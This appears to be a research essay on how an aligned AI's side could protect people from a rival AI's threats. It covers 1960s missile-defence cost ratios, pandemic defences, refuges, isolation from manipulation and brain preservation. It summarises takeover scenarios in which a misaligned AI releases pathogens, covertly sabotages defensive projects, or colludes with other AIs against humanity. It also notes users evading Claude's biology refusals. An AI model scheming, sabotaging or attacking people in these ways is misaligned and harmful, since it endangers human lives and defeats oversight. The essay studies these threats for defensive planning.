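In January 1964, Pentagon analysts completed *Damage Limiting*, a secret study of how the United States and the Soviet Union could protect their people and industry from a nuclear attack around 1970. They considered fallout and blast shelters, interceptors that would shoot down missiles and bombers near cities, and American missiles that would destroy Soviet missiles before launch. They assumed Soviet planners knew where the defences were and could choose to attack or avoid them.

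Shelters were at first the cheapest way to save lives. The table gives the analysts' estimates for an attack on American cities by 400 missiles, on top of a heavy attack on military targets. The last column shows what each programme costs per extra survivor compared with the one above it, calculated from their figures and an expected population of 210 million.

| Shelter programme | Total cost | Share of people surviving | Cost per extra survivor |
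|---|---|---|---|
| Existing protection | $0 | 30% | – |
| 70 million fallout spaces | $0.07 billion | 38% | about $4 |
| 230 million fallout spaces | $5.8 billion | 52% | about $200 |
| Fallout spaces, plus blast shelters in the 22 largest urban areas | $16.2 billion | 58% | about $800 |
| Fallout spaces, plus blast shelters in the 100 largest urban areas | $22.4 billion | 60% | about $1,500 |

Fallout shelters are a general countermeasure, because radioactive dust spreads widely and the same simple shelter helps wherever the bombs land. Blast shelters must be strong and near the explosion. The analysts found that a full fallout programme would save about a fifth of the population in any sizeable attack. After that, interceptors were a better investment than blast shelters, since they saved about as many people per dollar and also protected industry.

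An interceptor system worked mainly by raising the number of missiles the Soviet Union needed to be sure of destroying a city. A sensible attacker would respond by hitting undefended cities first. The analysts also found that if the United States defended cities only against missiles, the Soviet Union could attack them with bombers, and the money spent on interceptors would be wasted. But a matching bomber defence added only 5–10% to the cost of the missile defence, so defending against a second kind of attack does not always double the cost.

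Keeping up with a growing attack was much more expensive. A reliable Soviet missile cost about $25 million. The second column below gives the cost of offsetting one more such missile with shelters and defences near cities. The last two columns give total American spending per dollar of Soviet spending if the United States also attacked missile sites, assuming the Soviet Union spent $15 billion.

| Share of Americans surviving | Cost to offset one more missile near cities | Cost ratio with three Soviet missiles per site | Cost ratio with one Soviet missile per site |
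|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | – | 0.5 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 62% | $80 million | 0.9 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 69% | $140 million | 1.9 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 75% | $260 million | 3.3 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 82% | $500 million | – | – |

The cost of protection depends heavily on the survival rate required. Raising it from 54% to 75% made the defence about five to seven times as expensive, and a quarter of the population, more than 50 million people, would still die. The cost also depends on the attacker's skill. The Soviet Union could make each American missile less effective by spreading its own missiles over more sites. A highly capable AI would presumably plan at least that well, so the last column is probably the better guide.

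For a given survival rate, the cost of offsetting one more missile near cities stayed roughly constant over a wide range of attacks. The defender never had everything covered, because the attacker could always aim another missile at the same city. This supports Garfinkel and Dafoe's doubts about missile defence.

### Whether the defender could win the race

Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered a fuller investigation, directed by Air Force general Glenn Kent. *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), which appeared in September, was more encouraging. It added long-range interceptor aircraft and defences against Soviet submarines, and concluded that the United States could limit damage significantly at reasonable cost. If the United States spent as much on limiting damage as the Soviet Union spent on causing it, 70–75% of Americans would survive a Soviet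 second strike.

Kent's own account, in RAND's *Thinking About America's Defense*, is gloomier. The United States would have to spend $28 billion to keep 70% of its people alive against a Soviet force that cost $37 billion. The cheapest mix included $12.8 billion for missile defence, about $6 billion for offensive forces, $5.2 billion for civil defence, and smaller sums for stopping bombers and submarines. Kent's team found this mix by moving money between programmes until an extra dollar saved the same number of people in each.

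The published cost ratios were 0.8 to 1 for 70% survival and 1.7 to 1 for 90%. Kent recalled that these figures used the official exchange rate between the rouble and the dollar, which made Soviet weapons look too expensive. A correction raised the ratios to about 2 to 1 and probably 6 to 1. According to the September study, however, Kent's team had already priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them, which is hard to reconcile with his recollection. He was also writing decades later and had lost many of the graphs, so the higher ratios are uncertain. Still, both sets of ratios rise steeply as the required survival rate increases.

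According to Kent, McNamara concluded from the higher figures that the United States would probably lose this race and should avoid it. He also expected critics to point out that 70% survival meant 60 million dead. That year's draft memorandum to the president did not include limiting damage as a strategic objective. McNamara preferred a treaty with the Soviet Union restricting nationwide defences.

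Better information might have made the defence more attractive. In a later calculation, Kent imagined 1,000 American warheads heading for 1,000 Soviet targets, the richest quarter of which held half the total value. The Soviet defence had 200 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success, so it could expect to destroy 140 warheads. This would save 14% of the value if the defence fired without knowing where the warheads were going, but about 32% if radar showed which ones were heading for the 200 most valuable targets.

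The attacker could respond with decoys. If the defence had no such radar and could not tell decoys from warheads, 400 light balloons, taking up the space of 20 warheads, would reduce the saving from 14% to 11%. An aligned AI might similarly get much more protection from the same equipment by predicting attacks well, and a rival might undo some of that advantage by misleading the aligned AI.

### From cities to silos

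At first, the United States still planned to defend its cities. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to protect the country from a small attack, such as one China might launch. People living near the proposed sites objected to having nuclear weapons nearby. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used similar technology mainly to defend the silos that held American long-range missiles.

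Missile silos are easier to defend than people, partly because they are small concrete structures, but more importantly because not all of them need to survive. A country needs only enough surviving missiles to retaliate, so a defence that saves half of its silos has probably succeeded, but the same survival rate among its people would be a catastrophic failure.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited both superpowers from building nationwide defences. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they agreed to allow only one site each. The treaty limited spending on a race neither side expected to win, but it did so by leaving nearly everyone in both countries exposed.

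Both governments could accept this because each had cities to lose. In the September 1964 study, the Soviet Union faced much the same problem as the United States. To keep 60% of its people alive, it would have to spend 2.0 times what the United States spent on attacking it. The ratio rose to 3.2 for 70% and 5.9 for 80%. American planners had reached a similar conclusion about nuclear war as a whole. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes annual government studies of such a war. The 1958 study suggested that the United States would come out ahead despite terrible destruction, but by 1963 the planners no longer expected either side to come through a full exchange unharmed.

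Under these conditions, a defence could make people less safe. Kent's work in the 1980s suggested that partly effective missile defences would make a first strike more tempting, because the side that struck first might hope to stop the few missiles its enemy had left. The forum post *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* gives missile defence as an example of a defensive technology that can be destabilising. It argues that technologies have no fixed balance between attack and defence and that their effects depend largely on strategy and politics, although AI and especially biotechnology may be partial exceptions.

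An aligned AI could not count on a similar treaty with a rival that had no population, because only the aligned side would give anything up by promising to leave its people undefended. The aligned side would need to hold something else hostage, such as the computing clusters on Goldstein's proposed price list. If the rival had hidden its backups well enough, there might be no such hostage, and the aligned side would have to spend resources on protection that the superpowers chose to do without.

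### When an unfavourable ratio matters

A cost-exchange ratio above 1 does not by itself mean that the defender loses influence. Suppose the aligned side starts with resources *A* and the rival with *R*. The rival spends *a* on attacking people, and the aligned side has to spend *ka* to cancel it, where *k* is the cost-exchange ratio. The aligned side then has *A* − *ka* left and the rival has *R* − *a*. The aligned side's share falls only if

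*k* > *A*/*R*.

With a 99% share, the aligned side could therefore withstand any ratio below 99 to 1. At Kent's highest ratio of 6 to 1, a rival that spent half of its 1 unit on weapons would force the aligned side to spend 3 of its 99. The aligned side's share would still rise to about 99.5%, because the rival would have used up a much larger part of its resources. If the two sides started with 50 units each, the rival could spend 5 units at the same ratio, force the aligned side to spend 30, and reduce the aligned side's share to 31%.

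This calculation omits parts of the burden. Even with spending at Kent's ratio, a tenth of people could still die. The aligned side might also have to prepare for weapons that its rival could build but had not yet paid for, or make concessions while its defences were incomplete. Nuclear missiles are expensive, which helps the defender, but other weapons might not be. A rival with 1% of the world's resources could still impose a heavy burden if it had a weapon that cost more than 99 times as much to defend against as to use, and an engineered pathogen might be such a weapon.

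## Shielding people where they live

Engineered disease is the usual example of a weapon that takes few resources to use but many to defend against. Christiano and Shulman rely on it, and so does *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030, decides that people are in the way of its factories, and releases a dozen diseases that spread unnoticed before they turn lethal. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

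The aligned side could try to make it hard for pathogens to infect people in ordinary homes and workplaces. This would be a *protective posture*, a standing arrangement that makes people harder to harm or less useful to threaten. The burden depends mainly on whether defenders need a separate countermeasure for each pathogen or can rely on a few measures that work against nearly all of them.

### AI and biology in late 2026

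AI can already do some of the work that a biological attack would require. In September 2025 scientists used Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Many of the new viruses worked in the laboratory, and one differed by about 7% from anything known in nature. Richard Moulange, who specialises in AI and biosecurity, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in January 2026 that some outperformed the best natural ones.

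Moulange also cited the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments have gone wrong. Many experts had expected that most people would be unable to make biological weapons because they lacked this practical knowledge. Virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities and teams of them scored about 40%, while the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%.

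Later models are stronger. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of organisations in June 2026. By December 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* described OpenAI's newest flagship as highly capable in biology but no distinct step up from earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. This skill is useful for making medicines, so it should help defenders too.

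Aligned and unaligned AI both still need laboratories. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) noted that AI had made slower gains in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on physical experiments. An unaligned AI would need people or robots to run these experiments, which gives defenders some chance of noticing them.

Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some users try to get around this. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which people hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. But refusals only restrain human users and would not stop an unaligned AI that wanted a weapon for itself.

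Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1–2% and expected it to rise significantly in later years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives estimates for a much worse catastrophe, of any sort, in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity. A panel of experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The median forecasts of four leading AI models for the same years were 0.47% and 6%. These forecasts don't separate disease from other causes, or a hostile AI from human misuse, so they are little help in estimating how likely an unaligned AI would be to use a pathogen in a conflict with an aligned one.

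### Measures that work against any pathogen

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity work at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, set out a plan for general defences in *The Four Pillars* (2025). The plan starts from the view that preparing a medicine for each known threat will fail against a determined attacker, who can alter a known pathogen or create one nobody anticipated. But every pathogen has to enter the body, and one that could cause a global catastrophe can be detected because it has to spread widely and do harm. The lungs are the hardest entrance to protect, because they have a large surface and people cannot stop breathing for long.

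Snyder-Beattie therefore puts early detection, protective equipment and clean indoor spaces ahead of medicine, to keep people alive and industry running until medicine arrives. The team behind the plan thinks it could cut the worst biological risks by at least half, Wiblin said when introducing an interview with Snyder-Beattie for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Detection matters because people won't wear masks against a disease they haven't heard of. A PCR test, like those used for COVID-19, finds only genetic sequences that its makers already know. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, so it can detect new pathogens. Snyder-Beattie wants any new pathogen to be widely recognised at least a month before most people would have caught it. If infections double every three days, they multiply by about 1,000 in a month, so the pathogen has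 to be recognised by the time about 0.1% of the world, or 8 million people, have caught it. Snyder-Beattie estimates that initial programmes could meet this target for less than about $100 million a year.

*Securing civilization against catastrophic pandemics* calls a pandemic "Stealth" when a fast-spreading virus with a long incubation period, like HIV's, infects most of humanity. Detection is the main defence against this. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, everyone knows about the disease, but it is so lethal and contagious that the workers who deliver food, water and power die or stay at home, and society collapses. Those workers need better masks. Snyder-Beattie compares the main options by their *protection factor*, which is the number of particles a person would breathe in without the device divided by the number they breathe in with it.

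| Equipment | Protection factor | Price each |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | under 10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | about 10–100 | $0.50–$1 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | about 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 |
| Powered respirator with a fan | about 10,000 | $600–$2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | about 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 |

Disposable masks may not protect people well enough. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis in which N95s failed to keep indoor workers safe from a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) also considers it prohibitively expensive to stockpile enough disposable masks, and warns that in an emergency the whole world would be buying from the same few manufacturers.

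Snyder-Beattie favors the reusable respirator, a rubbery half-mask with replaceable filters. The filters last six months, and the mask can be stored for more than ten years. If it also filters exhaled air, two people wearing masks with a protection factor of 100 reduce the exposure between them by a factor of 10,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* reports that these masks typically cost $20–$40 and that one can last a worker thousands of shifts.

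Studies suggest that protecting 12–45 million American workers would keep essential services going while everyone else stayed at home. Snyder-Beattie thinks the United States could stockpile 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, or less than $17 each. Governments have been considering much smaller numbers. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommended a first federal purchase of 200,000, less than 1% of that stockpile.

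### Cleaner indoor air

People also need places where they can take their masks off. Filters remove pathogens from indoor air, and ultraviolet light kills or disables them. Engineers measure both in *equivalent air changes per hour*, the number of times an hour fresh air would have to replace all the air in the room to have the same effect. If the air in a room mixes well, the amount of pathogen in it is inversely proportional to the total rate of removal, so going from 2 changes an hour to 12 leaves a sixth as much.

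Far-ultraviolet (far-UVC) lamps use a short wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they can shine while people are in the room. *Exploring Far-UVC* (Benzo, 2025) describes one of the most promising experiments, in which far-UVC had the same effect as 184 air changes an hour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends at least 5. But evidence from real buildings was still lacking. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* estimates that various kinds of germicidal ultraviolet light can reduce airborne spread of disease by 30–75%. It considers far-UVC likely to be safe but calls for more study of its effects on eyes and indoor pollution.

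Filters and lamps cost about the same in small rooms. *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* (Kaufman, 2026) estimates that a $500 lamp in a room of 30 square metres costs $53 over five years for each equivalent air change per hour. The cheapest filter also costs $53 at full speed, but it is then so loud that people tend to unplug it. Running it at half speed doubles the cost. In a room eight times as big, the lamp costs $230 per air change and the filter at half speed costs $848, because light reaches further in a large room, whereas a filter cleans the same volume of air in any room.

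Lamps compare less well with filters against an unknown pathogen. Kaufman's estimate of 11.6 air changes an hour for a new lamp is the median for 25 bacteria and viruses, with values ranging from about 0.4 to 44, so a lamp might do almost nothing to an untested microbe. A filter's performance is more predictable because it catches particles by their physical properties. It also removes smoke and dust, which gives people a reason to run it when there is no pandemic.

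### Medicine, food and water

In 2021 the Group of Seven adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Its fifth progress report, covered by Devex, describes encouraging progress. But 100 days is too slow for the fastest pandemics. If infections doubled every three days, a single infection could in principle become 8 billion in about 100 days. If the outbreak were detected a month before nearly everyone was infected, a vaccine would be about 70 days late. For the vaccine to arrive in time, masks, isolation and clean air would have to lengthen the doubling time from three days to ten. Factories would still have to make billions of doses.

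Vaccines that already exist when an attack starts would avoid this delay. Moulange pointed to several in the later stages of clinical trials that are meant to protect against whole families of viruses, such as all influenzas or all coronaviruses. Governments could give them to soldiers and essential workers in advance, though they might fail against a pathogen from outside those families. The US government's preparedness agency, ASPR (2026), attributes about 65% of its estimated five-year funding need to emerging diseases and to products that work against several threats. It also reports that its stockpile budget has not kept up with the cost of what it is supposed to store.

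Food could become the limiting factor if a pathogen persisted outdoors. *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* (2026), by a member of Snyder-Beattie's team, warns that outdoor farming could become impossible for a year or more in the worst case. Bacteria that feed on methane, or algae in closed tanks, might eventually replace crops, but the factories would take time to build. The post therefore proposes that at least three major industrial economies increase their food stockpiles by a quarter by the end of 2027. Water is easier to protect than air because people can disinfect it before drinking it, but water systems still need workers and power.

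### A budget for eight billion people

The table gives a rough cost for equipping everyone, using the prices above where they exist. The number of lamps and the prices of vaccines, food and water are guesses, and the last column is based on an assumed world output of $120 trillion a year.

| Item | Assumption | Cost | Share of a year's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | One per person at $20 | $160 billion | 0.13% |
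| Clean air | One $500 lamp for every two people | $2,000 billion | 1.67% |
| Detection | $1 billion a year for five years, ten times Snyder-Beattie's yearly figure | $5 billion | under 0.01% |
| Vaccines | Two doses per person at $10 each, including delivery | $160 billion | 0.13% |
| Food | 90 days of grain per person, at 0.6 kg a day and $0.50 per kg, including storage | $216 billion | 0.18% |
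| Water | A container and disinfectant for each person at $5 | $40 billion | 0.03% |
| **Total** | | **about $2.6 trillion** | **about 2.2%** |

This is about $320 per person, or about 0.4% of world output each year if spread over five years. The total leaves out installation, training, maintenance, respirator filters after the first six months, and child-sized respirators. Electricity for the lamps would add only about $66 billion over five years, at Kaufman's estimate of $16.50 per lamp.

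Lamps account for more than three-quarters of the total, and they wear out. Kaufman assumes that a lamp drops to 70% of its initial output after 11,000 hours, which is five years at six hours a day but only about 15 months if it runs continuously. Replacing all the lamps every five years would cost $400 billion a year at today's price.

The total cost depends heavily on the protection standard. If only essential workers got respirators, and they made up the same share of the world's population as 30 million people do of the United States population, the world would need about 700 million respirators. At $20 each, they would cost $14 billion, or about 0.01% of world output. Giving everyone a $600 powered respirator would cost $4.8 trillion, or 4% of world output, excluding the cost of lamps.

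These sums are small for a war, though large for a public health programme. If the aligned side controlled half the world's resources and paid the whole $2.6 trillion out of a year's output, its share would fall from 50% to about 49%. The cost is also nearly fixed, so rapid economic growth would soon make it minor. Estimates like this are the best reason to think that protecting people from disease could be a bearable burden.

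However, many people could not pay for their own protection. A reader in Nigeria pointed out to Kaufman that the $500 lamp costs about nine months' pay at the country's minimum wage. An aligned AI that served all of humanity would have to pay for these people's protection, or accept that a rival could threaten the poorest half of the world more easily than the rest.

Actual preparations are far behind. In March 2026, the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* announced funding of roughly £14 per person for measures including surveillance, testing, vaccines and protective equipment. *10 big projects* counts only about 160 people worldwide who work full-time on reducing the risk that biology poses to human survival. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building layered defences before AI-enabled bioweapons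 become undeniably advanced or someone uses one.

### What would still get through

The hardest biological case is *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of those in normal life. Human immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they might persist in soil, water and dust because few natural predators could eat them. Moulange put them at least ten years away, but noted that some leading biologists worry AI could shorten this. If the environment were infectious, masking other people would not help, so a respirator that cuts exposure 100-fold would provide only that protection, instead of the 10,000-fold reduction when both people wear one.

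Homes would also have to keep out unfiltered air. Snyder-Beattie suggests that people might improvise clean rooms from household fans, insulation and similar materials. *10 big projects* reports that colleagues using tape and towels reduced the hardest-to-filter particles by a factor of about 30 in rough early tests. The goal is for ordinary families to achieve a factor of at least 1,000, so the method is far from ready.

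Masks work only while people wear them. Snyder-Beattie expects people to be careful if infection means certain death. This is plausible for a short emergency, but a rival could wait until people grew tired of being careful, or spread rumours that the danger had passed. Masks, lamps and vaccines also don't protect people from armed drones or the bombing of a power station.

Defences against disease could therefore push an attacker towards other weapons. In the comments on *Focus on broad and passive defense technologies*, one participant was not very worried about this, because disease is probably the most dangerous weapon available to attackers with few resources. That is more reassuring about terrorists than about a rival AI with factories and robots, which would have alternatives. But if those alternatives required more resources or took longer to prepare, the defences would still have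 reduced what the AI could demand.

### Who would build the defences

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the strongest case that defences like these could defeat an attack by advanced AI. He objects that the scenario gives Consensus-1 almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are today, even though cancer has been cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields and forests with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

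Buterin guesses that better air would divide the spread of an airborne disease by 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, within his overall estimate of 10 to 20. Buterin thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Without immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, and a disease stops growing only when each case causes fewer than one more, so a factor of 18 would be just about enough to stop measles but 10 would be too low. The factor of 4 for air is also optimistic, since it matches the top of the 30–75% range for ultraviolet light.

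Imperfect defences can still be useful. Buterin concedes that a biological war would still be extremely dangerous, but argues that a high chance that its attack would at least partly fail could deter an AI that already held a powerful position. This argument is stronger for an AI with a lot to lose from retaliation than for one with a secure backup. Buterin also requires that local authorities outside the hostile AI's control run physical security, that the AI be unable to hack all their defences at once, and that it not control information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

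Kokotajlo (2025) shared Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and the replies appear below that post. Kokotajlo's main objection is that there may be no friendly second-strongest AI. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. The leading AIs are all misaligned, and they use their lead to prevent rivals from appearing. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

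This objection defeats Buterin's argument as a reply to *AI 2027*, but it describes a world without an aligned side. Where there is a capable aligned AI, Kokotajlo agrees that it could work with a technology company to prepare countermeasures quickly enough to foil any particular attack, such as one with bioweapons. The important question is then how far the aligned AI can lag behind its rival and still prepare them in time.

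Kokotajlo fears that six months is too far behind the lead. A more advanced AI might think of a strategy that the AI behind it had missed, or find a way to sabotage the countermeasures. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the lead, but expects the extra work of alignment to set a careful company back by more than that. Tom Davidson replied that six months seems fine when both an AI takeover and the rollout of physical infrastructure would take years.

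A six-month lag matters more the faster AI improves. If AI's abilities double every six months, the follower is always half as capable as the leader, but if they double every month, it is only a sixty-fourth as capable. Buterin similarly said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, but a small lead gets larger if growth itself speeds up.

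Davidson's argument also depends on what the rival needs to build. A pathogen takes much less construction than a global network of lamps, so the rival might be ready to attack while most buildings were still unprotected. But if the rival needed human workers and took several years to replace them, the aligned side would have those years to install its defences, and starting six months late would not matter much.

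Sabotage is a danger even if there is plenty of time for the rollout. Kokotajlo imagined a misaligned AI that conspicuously funds many defensive projects but neglects the ones that would actually stop it. Davidson suggested asking the AI for its 50 most promising ideas while human experts separately make their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such a gap meant, since the public does not conclude that OpenAI is evil whenever it neglects a reform that outside experts favour. Finnveden replied that a company has far more power over its own AIs than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo then granted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences.

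Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected more simply that people seldom build defences in advance, even when they could. His example was AI-induced psychosis, delusions that conversations with chatbots seem to encourage. Before it appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of such delusions. The small respirator purchases and the shortage of biosecurity workers fit this pattern. An aligned AI could do much of the planning and manufacturing itself, but it would still need permission to install lamps in people's bedrooms.

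Abram Demski objected that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that humans can list, so Buterin proved little by showing that each known method might fail. Demski also thought that the defensive technology would have to come from AI, and that if all the best AIs had joined one coalition, they could fail to produce it or produce poor versions. Even hundreds of competing companies might not prevent this, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

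General defences partly answer Demski's first point. A respirator with good filters protects against a germ that nobody has imagined, as long as the germ has to reach the lungs through the air, but not against an unimagined weapon that works some other way. Buterin acknowledges that the biological measures do not cover mirror life or the mosquito-sized killer drones that *AI 2027* expects from 2029, but thinks neither could deliver such a sudden and complete victory. Drones, at least, have to be manufactured, and making billions of them would give the aligned side more to detect and more time to respond than preparing a few vials of a germ.

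## Sheltering, storing or copying the principal

Respirators and clean air would protect people while they live roughly as they do now. The aligned side could also move people out of a rival's reach, block the rival's messages to them, or preserve them in a form harder to destroy than a living body. Most of these measures would disrupt people's lives much more, and some would protect an AI's instructions without saving the people who gave them.

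### Refuges

A refuge is a shelter where a group can live for a long time without outside help. At the grain ration and price in the earlier budget, feeding 5,000 people in a refuge for ten years would cost about $5.5 million. Feeding eight billion people for ten years would cost about $8.8 trillion and use up several years of the world's harvests.

The Pentagon's 1964 study *Damage Limiting* priced 230 million fallout spaces at about $25 each, or roughly $250 in today's money. At $250 each, spaces for the whole world would cost about $2 trillion. But people could leave a fallout shelter after a few weeks, once most of the radiation had faded, whereas a hostile AI might still be outside after ten years. It could also search for them, as in the passage of *AI 2027* that Buterin quotes, where drones find people in bunkers and on submarines.

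Building more refuges helps most if they fail independently. In the earlier example of eight refuges, the chance that at least one survived was 99.6%. If there is also a 20% chance that the rival can find and destroy all eight, for instance by stealing the builders' records, the chance of at least one surviving falls to about 80%.

A refuge for 5,000 people would save fewer than one person in a million. The aligned AI would still have people to instruct it, and the refuge would meet a protection standard that requires only the species to survive, but not one that requires most people to live.

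How much a refuge weakens threats of extinction depends on how much people care about later generations. Suppose they count the deaths of everyone now alive as a harm of 100, and the loss of all later generations as another 900. If giving in to a threat would reduce the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points, their AI should concede up to 200. A refuge certain to survive would preserve the later generations and lower that limit to 20. If people cared only about those now alive, the limit would be about 20 with or without the refuge.

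Most people would probably accept refuges, because building them changes little for those who stay outside. Deciding who gets a place would be harder. If political leaders took the places, a rival could no longer frighten them by threatening their lives, but the leaders would have less personal reason to protect everyone else.

### Isolation from manipulation

A rival could also change what people want without physically harming them. In the fifth entry of *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano points out that if an AI's goal is whatever a particular person wants, an opponent can make the AI work loyally towards the opponent's ends by changing what that person wants. An AI that only wants paperclips does not have this weakness.

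A rival might need to manipulate fewer people than it would need to kill. Suppose people settle their AI's instructions by a vote that stands at 55% to 45%. A rival that changed the minds of just over 5% of voters would reverse the result, while killing a random 5% would leave the majority in place. In the comments on the essay, Christiano also worried that people would give their resources directly to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and he thought this failure probably belonged on his list.

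The remedy is for people to stop talking to each other except in tightly controlled settings. Christiano thinks this is easier than defending them physically, but that they may not be willing to do it. People might be fairly happy to keep away from physical dangers, but giving up contact with other people would be a much greater sacrifice.

Isolating people from a rival AI protects the instructions they give their own AI. It also stops the rival from creating a panic, since people who never hear a threat cannot order their AI to give in to it. Their AI would still hear the threat and care whether people died, so the rival could keep bargaining with it directly. Isolated people would also depend on their AI for nearly everything they knew, so they would have little chance of noticing a subtle flaw in it.

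Buterin suggests a milder remedy, giving each person a loyal AI on their own device that warns them about manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Buterin thinks a persuasive AI would then face a person helped by an AI only slightly less capable. Protecting everyone this way would take time, but Buterin argues that protecting politicians, civil servants and some company staff may be enough if the crucial decisions all fall within one election cycle.

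That would not help if the rival could get what it wanted by persuading voters. The proposal also assumes that exposing manipulation is about as easy as carrying it out, which nobody has tested with AIs far more persuasive than humans. But people would accept a personal adviser much more readily than isolation, and many already ask AI for advice.

### Preserved brains

Christiano's most extreme suggestion was to store humans until the conflict was over, which he expected to make most people very unhappy. Nobody can yet store a living person and revive them. Research on preserving brains has made progress, mostly in keeping their structure intact.

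In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published a method called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. A chemical fixative first locks the brain's tissue in place, and a kind of antifreeze then prevents ice damage as technicians cool it to very low temperatures. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* shows electron microscope pictures of a pig brain that McIntyre and Fahy preserved this way. In 2018 the pig brain won the foundation's prize for preserving a large mammal's *connectome*, the pattern of connections between its neurons.

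A team associated with the company Nectome has since adapted the method for use after death. Future Timeline (2026) reports that the team preserved the fine structure of a whole pig brain, including its synapses, and worked out timing that might suit people who choose physician-assisted death. Researchers have recovered function only in small samples of brain tissue. According to *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, a 2026 blog post that quotes press coverage of the work, a team must start washing out the blood and fixing the tissue within about 14 minutes after the heart stops, because clotting does irreversible damage after that. Few victims of a surprise attack would have a trained team beside them in time.

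There is less evidence from human brains. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* examines a 2026 preprint about brains that researchers cooled with an antifreeze called M22. When they partly washed the M22 out, they found neurons that seemed to have exploded. They reported that they could prevent this but had not yet published the data. Their human results came from one 73-year-old cancer patient, whose brain had suffered serious damage from lack of blood before preservation began.

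In *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Kenneth Hayworth, the neuroscientist who started the prize, asks critics to separate what companies now sell from what scientists and doctors could achieve if they began serious research. The distinction is fair, but an aligned AI planning for a conflict in the near future would have to rely on methods that already exist or that it could develop quickly.

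Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* currently lists $45,000 to preserve one brain and $100,000 to preserve the rest of the body with it. At the lower price, preserving eight billion brains would cost $360 trillion, about three years of world output. Most of the price pays for getting technicians to a dying person quickly, so planned preservation on a large scale should cost much less. It could still be slow. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* reports that antifreeze took about ten months to spread all the way through fixed human brains soaked in it, and that freezing tissue too early appeared to let ice crystals form.

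If storage worked, it would make people much easier to guard. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, so eight billion of them, without packaging, would fit in a cube about 210 metres on each side. An aligned AI could divide them among a few deep vaults, where they would not need food or clean air. The rival could not manipulate them, but it could still threaten to destroy the vaults, each of which would hold a huge number of people who could not run away.

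Stored people also cannot tell their AI what to do during the conflict. Storage would therefore save them only as people the AI values, provided that someone eventually revived them.

With present methods, preserving a healthy person means killing them in the hope that later technology can revive them. If revival had a 20% chance of working, preserving people before an attack would save lives on average only if more than 80% of them would otherwise have died. For someone who is already dying, even a small chance is an improvement. Preservation therefore makes more sense as a last resort for victims than as a way to prepare for an attack.

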